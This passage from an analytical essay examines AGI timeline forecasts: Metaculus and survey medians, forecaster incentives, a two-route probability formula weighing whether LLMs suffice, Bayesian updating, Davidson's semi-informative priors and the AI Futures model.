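Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, gives earlier dates than the surveys. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. The median for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also finds that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

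80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict in one way and too loose in another. It includes a robotics test, which an AI could fail while doing every office job. But it doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote work. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may lead them to expect faster progress than others do.

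A market on whether the first AGI will be an LLM, or at least a transformer, would address the dispute more directly. There appears to be no heavily traded market of this kind, and one would be hard to settle. Judges would have to decide which system was the first AGI, then whether to call it an LLM. They might disagree about a system that updates its weights every night, as the engineer and the critic did. A market on transformers would avoid some of that argument, but V-JEPA 2 also uses a transformer, so LeCun could be right about LLMs even if people who bet on transformers won. The company that built the system might also keep its design secret.

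The long wait would discourage traders even if everyone agreed on the rules. Suppose a trader in late 2026 thinks there is a 50% chance that the first AGI will be an LLM, arriving in 2029, and a 50% chance that it will be something else, arriving in 2040. A share that pays $1 if the first AGI is an LLM and a share that pays $1 if it isn't would each have an expected payout of 50 cents. But if the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the LLM share would be worth only 44 cents today, and the other only 29 cents, because the money would be tied up for 14 years. The trader would buy the LLM share only below 44 cents, and bet against LLMs only when it cost more than 71 cents. Between those prices the trader would stay out, so a price of 65 cents wouldn't show that people who know the subject think LLMs are more likely than not to become AGI.

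### Incentives and expertise

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. People at the leading AI companies may be less sceptical because they can see models that outsiders can't, because many own shares whose value depends on those models, or because people who expect rapid progress tend to take jobs there. Interviews can't show how much each reason matters. AI Impacts recruits for its surveys from places where the leading companies now publish less, so it probably includes too few of their staff. The difference between the two groups suggests that a broader sample would give earlier dates.

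Founders of rival programmes have a different incentive. Silver, Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun need investors or partners to believe that LLMs will fall short and that their own approach could work soon enough to be worth funding. That could bias them against LLMs and towards early dates for a successor. LeCun's estimate that his plan would take at least another decade is more persuasive because such a long timeline doesn't help him raise money, although he gave it in 2024, before he had a company to fund.

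Academics have less money at stake, and many know the alternatives to LLMs well. But few universities can afford to train the largest models, so academics have more to contribute if progress depends on new ideas. An academic who has spent 20 years on symbolic reasoning benefits professionally if AI turns out to need it.

Superforecasters usually have no stake in any approach, but they earned their reputation mainly on political questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting technology decades ahead. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition, according to 80,000 Hours. FRI's 2026 figures imply about 40% by 2047 on a different definition. If superforecasters' views can change this much in four years, their current median should not carry much weight against a specific argument about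 what LLMs lack or how soon someone could supply it.

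## How to put the uncertainty into a forecast

A survey median mixes the answers of people who expect LLMs to become AGI with those of people who expect something else to replace them. A forecaster can keep the two possibilities apart by estimating each one and then adding them up. Let w be the probability that the current approach, meaning LLMs with gradual additions, would be enough for AGI if developers had as long as they needed. Then

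P(AGI by year T) = w × P(the current approach gets there by T) + (1 − w) × P(researchers find and scale up a sufficient successor by T).

Note that w has no date in it, so someone could set it at 0.95 and still think AGI is unlikely by 2036.

### A ten-year example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster is evenly divided about LLMs, so w is 0.5, and thinks that if LLMs are enough, there is an 80% chance they will get there within ten years. On the other route, suppose a new approach takes three years to scale up, so researchers must find it within seven. The transformer is nine years old, so the Lindy formula gives a 7/(9 + 7), or 44%, chance of another advance that large in time. If half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the second route has a 22% chance. The forecast is

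0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.51.

A sceptic who sets w at 0.2 and keeps everything else the same gets 34%. Even someone who sets w at zero gets 22%.

The table shows how the forecast changes when one input moves and the others stay put.

| Input | Range tried | Forecast if w = 0.5 | Forecast if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.2 to 0.8 | 34% to 68% | – |
| Chance that LLMs arrive in time, if they are enough | 50% to 95% | 36% to 58% | 28% to 37% |
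| Share of big advances that would be enough | 20% to 80% | 44% to 58% | 23% to 44% |
| Scale-up lag | 9 years to 1 year | 43% to 53% | 20% to 36% |

The forecast depends most on w, and each 0.1 added to w raises it by nearly six points. For the sceptic, the largest remaining uncertainty is whether the next big advance would be enough. People who doubt LLMs rarely discuss that question, although most of their forecast depends on it. The choice of formula for discoveries matters less. Assuming a constant rate of one advance every 17.5 years gives a 33% chance of an advance within seven years instead of 44%, which lowers the first forecast from 51% to 48%.

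A forecaster also has to decide what counts as the current approach and keep to it. Suppose 0.2 of the original 0.5 came from LLMs that retrain themselves every night. A critic could call those a successor, which would lower w to 0.3. But the second route would then include an approach that already partly exists, and its chance of success would rise from 22% to about 38%. The total would still be 51%, so a forecaster whose total falls after relabeling a system has made a mistake.

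### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the possibility that LLMs could reach general intelligence but another approach does so first. Including it adds about two percentage points in the example. Other omitted factors are harder to account for because they make the two routes depend on each other.

The second term applies only if LLMs are not enough, and research might look quite different in that case. Scott Alexander expects laboratories to turn to new ideas as soon as scaling stops working, but a plateau could drive away the investors who fund those ideas. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) compares AI to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, then grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Someone extrapolating from the mid-1960s would have expected people on Mars, but NASA's share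 fell by half within another five years and never recovered.

If the industry redirects its efforts and does 14 years' worth of research in the seven available, the chance of a big advance rises to 14/23, or 61%, and the overall forecast rises to 55%. If it instead loses funding and does only three and a half years' worth, the chance falls to 28% and the forecast to 47%.

LLMs could have the same accelerating effect by doing some of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), considers continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits on LLMs. He doubts that either would stop LLMs from automating most AI research, and he expects new paradigms to follow soon after that. If he is right, a low w should hardly push back the forecast date for AGI. However, LLMs that could do most AI research would probably be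 close to AGI on many definitions, so they may help most in the cases where a successor is least necessary.

AGI might also need more than one missing component. If it needs two, each with an independent 44% chance of being discovered in time, the chance of getting both is only 19%. If there is a 50% chance that the two together are enough, the forecast drops to 45%. On the other hand, the example counts an insufficient advance as a final failure, although another advance could follow.

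### Updating on a plateau

Suppose LLMs stop improving for two years. How far should w fall? That depends on how much more likely a plateau is if LLMs are insufficient than if they are sufficient. Say the chances are 60% and 20%, a ratio of three to one. Starting from w = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

w = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

With the other inputs unchanged, the ten-year forecast falls from 51% to 36%. It should probably fall a little further, because even if LLMs can reach general intelligence, a plateau makes them less likely to do so within ten years.

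Under the same assumptions, two years without a plateau should raise w to 0.67, because steady progress had an 80% chance if LLMs are enough and a 40% chance if they aren't. Before the two years begin, a plateau has a 40% chance overall, so the weighted average of the two possible values of w is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.67, which is 0.5 again. A sceptic who would lower w after a plateau therefore has to raise it if the plateau doesn't come. Sceptics who predicted a plateau in 2024 and again in 2025 should have changed their forecasts by now, unless they never thought a plateau was much more likely if LLMs aren't enough than if they are.

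The three-to-one ratio applies only to some plateaus. If progress stops because a war cuts off chip supplies, the ratio is close to one and w should hardly change, though the first route will take longer. If progress stops while companies are still multiplying their computing power by ten, the ratio could be far more than three.

Each year without AGI is also evidence that LLMs aren't enough. In the example, the chance of missing the ten-year deadline is 20% if LLMs are enough and 78% if AGI needs a successor. So if AGI hasn't arrived by late 2036, w should be about 0.2, and most of the forecast from then on will depend on successors.

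### Carlini's wide error bars

Carlini wrote in March 2025 that neither of two futures would surprise him. In one, LLMs do most economically useful intellectual work better than human experts within three to five years. In the other, LLMs are cheaper and better in ordinary ways after five years, but nothing fundamental has changed. He expected something between the two, but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

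Carlini argues that nobody has found a limit on LLMs comparable to a law of nature. Physics explains why no tower or hot air balloon can reach the moon. Critics of LLMs have named a series of tasks that they think LLMs can't do, and LLMs have since done many of them. Carlini used to be a critic himself, and around 2021 he was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He still believes something will stop LLMs from improving exponentially, but says he has "no earthly idea" what. He wrote this a week before joining Anthropic, and he says he had no inside information.

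The absence of a known limit doesn't show that LLMs have none. Carlini acknowledges this when he asks who has the burden of proof and can't decide. His argument works best as a reason to avoid values of w near zero or one, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.7.

A middling value of w already produces very wide error bars. The example gives a 26% chance of AGI within four years, 51% within ten and 71% within fifty, assuming that LLMs, if they are enough, have the same chance of reaching it each year. The last figure would be higher if we allowed for a second advance after one that wasn't enough. Reporting only the median of about ten years hides a substantial chance that AGI arrives before 2031 and another that it arrives after 2076.

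### Which observations would be informative

Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down, in advance, a task that would change their minds if an LLM did it. His candidates include learning a new board game from its rules, producing work better than anything in the training data, and, hardest on his list, creating new knowledge. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis would seem to meet the last of these, but Carlini had already noted that "new" usually means applying old ideas to a different problem. A sceptic who meant new concepts can still say that the test hasn't been met. A useful commitment has to define terms like "new" before the result comes in.

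Evidence changes w only when the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand. An LLM miscounting the letters in a word barely changes w, since enthusiasts also expect silly mistakes. High revenue is weak evidence about human-like learning, because Sutskever expects LLM companies to earn a great deal even if their progress stalls.

Further success on software tasks that a program can easily check has also become weak evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. The author had expected a ratio of about four. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. Many sceptics already expect LLMs to do best where answers are easy to check, so another record of this kind need not change their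 view.

Data on ordinary work inside companies is more informative, but people interpret it differently. In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from OpenAI and Google fall far below the extrapolated horizons. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. Redwood Research estimates that the gap isn't growing rapidly. If Naam is right and the gap keeps widening for another year, w should fall, because people who expect LLMs to reach AGI mostly expect them to improve at messy work too.

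A test of long projects could separate the two sides further. Suppose believers give a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an LLM agent with fixed weights will join an unfamiliar research project, work on it for a month and improve at it as much as a good new employee would. Sceptics such as Byrnes might say 10%. Starting from w = 0.5, success would raise w to 0.86 and failure would lower it to 0.31. Kokotajlo is similarly watching how an AI's performance improves as it spends longer on a task, and how far that curve is from the human one.

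Running Byrnes's linear algebra experiment on a model as large as the leading ones would be quicker than waiting for economic effects. For the second route, the most informative result would be a non-LLM approach that does worse than LLMs at small scale but overtakes them as both receive more computation. Another large funding round would be much weaker evidence.

### How published forecasts treat a missing idea

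The simplest published method extends a trend. AI Futures Project estimated in late 2025 that the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that general intelligence requires an idea LLMs lack. It gives the right date only if LLMs are enough or, as Alexander suggests, a successor takes over soon enough to keep the trend unchanged.

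Forecasts based on computing power estimate how much computation a human brain uses, or how much it would take to train something like one, and predict that AGI will arrive when developers can afford that amount. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted dates in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Cotra treated better methods as gradually reducing the computation required. That works well if progress consists of many small improvements, but if AGI needs one particular insight, a developer without it could fail even with a thousand times the brain's computation.

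AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have a surprisingly good record, and Kurzweil's and Legg's do look better today than most people's forecasts from 2000. But Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart, and nobody can score the other forecasts until AGI arrives.

### Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately ignores how AI works. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into the field each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

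Davidson begins by treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 years without AGI by 2020, the rule implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, a 91% chance within ten years.

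Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/X. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower that chance, the probability of success in the next m years after n failures is

m / (X + n + m − 1).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to 1 gives the version of Lindy's law that Alexander uses. A larger X means the problem looked harder from the start. Davidson chooses a range of 100 to 1,000, with a central estimate of 300, based on how long people took to develop other ambitious technologies and prove famous conjectures. With X at 300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

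Davidson also tries counting effort instead of years. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, the chance is 15%. Both are higher than the estimate from counting years because research and computation have been growing fast, so many trials fit into a few years. Davidson starts with a 30% weight on each of the three methods and 10% on AGI being impossible. His central estimate is 8% by 2036, and other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18%.

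One of his extensions assumes that AGI requires several separate achievements. This lowers the chance of success in the first decades of a field but hardly changes the figure for 2036, because researchers may already have completed some of the achievements without anyone knowing which ones mattered.

Davidson's method is a useful check on very small probabilities. X would have to be nearly 7,000 for the calendar-year version to produce Yarrow Bouchard's figure of under 0.1% within seven years, and Davidson thinks it hard to justify anything above 3,000. Bouchard could answer that the estimate uses a stricter definition and relies on evidence about today's AI, which Davidson deliberately set aside. That evidence would then have to be strong enough to support such a low number, because the age of the field alone doesn't.

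The method's main weakness is that it ignores what AI can already do. According to Epoch AI, Davidson acknowledged that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. Today the same omission probably makes them too low. Extended to the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and it would give the same figure if LLMs had never existed. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objects that the idea of a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, and calls the method useless. That goes too far, because every forecast of something unprecedented needs a starting point, but Davidson himself says the first-trial probability affects his answer more than any other input, and it rests largely on judgement.

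### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project combines trends with a model of how AI could speed up AI research. The model starts with METR's time horizons and estimates when a company could hand all its programming to AI. It then estimates how soon AI would match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI would improve after that. It allows for slower growth in computing power and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

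Changing the one parameter that controls that second allowance can move the date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. A simpler model is easier to check, but leaving out a parameter doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its value.

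The main steps of the AI Futures model don't include w or anything like it. Its forecasters allow for missing ideas mostly by adjusting the results afterwards. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept a 6% chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050. The medians alone therefore leave out most of what these forecasters think about LLMs falling short.

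*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It moved partly because of new data, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was calling it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. It added two other ways to set the threshold, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

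Then METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, all the forecasters say that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts months before they did, and that some have now changed them too much.

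METR's report is good evidence about speed, and it should raise the chance that either route finishes within ten years. It is much weaker evidence about w, because if LLMs lack something essential, faster improvement at well-specified tasks could bring them to their limit sooner.

### Does the yearly chance fall after 2030?

Some forecasters expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later, because they think computation will grow much more slowly once developers can't keep raising their spending so fast. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation has a 20% chance of producing AGI. If computation grows fourfold a year, the yearly chance is about 13%. If growth slows to 40% a year, the yearly chance falls to about 3%.

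A slowdown in scaling mainly affects the first route, in which LLMs themselves reach general intelligence. A successor depends more on ideas, and researchers can keep having ideas when budgets stop growing. Universities may also be able to afford experiments by 2035 that only a large company could afford in 2026. So the yearly chance of general intelligence should fall after scaling slows, but by less for someone who doubts LLMs can reach it than for someone who expects them to. It would fall further if the end of rapid scaling also ended the investment boom that now pays for alternatives.

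### Two opposite mistakes

Anyone who assumes there will be no AGI if LLMs fail is setting the second term to zero. In the ten-year example, this lowers the forecast from 51% to 40% when w is 0.5 and from 34% to 16% when w is 0.2, so the people most confident that LLMs will fail make the largest error. A critic in 2016 could have made the same mistake by concluding that software would never hold a good conversation about any subject because LSTMs, then the leading design, never would. The critic may well have been right about LSTMs, but ChatGPT, which used a different design, came out six years later.

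The opposite mistake is to assume that some unnamed breakthrough will arrive whenever one is needed. In the formula, this gives the second route the same 80% chance as the first, so the forecast is 80% whatever the value of w. For the sceptic with w at 0.2, the error is 46 points, compared with 18 for the first mistake. Carlini quotes a 1970s prediction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years. Researchers did find new methods afterwards, but finding good enough ones took decades.

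Alexander's advice to extrapolate from LLMs even if they fall short of general intelligence comes close to this second mistake, though his estimate of a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years does not. To justify an 80% chance, a forecaster would have to name an approach that is nearly ready or show that LLMs are already speeding up the search for one.

For many decisions, the total probability matters less than how it is divided between early and late dates. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A government that accepted the 51% forecast would have to prepare for a one-in-four chance of AGI within four years and also keep funding research that might not matter until the 2040s.
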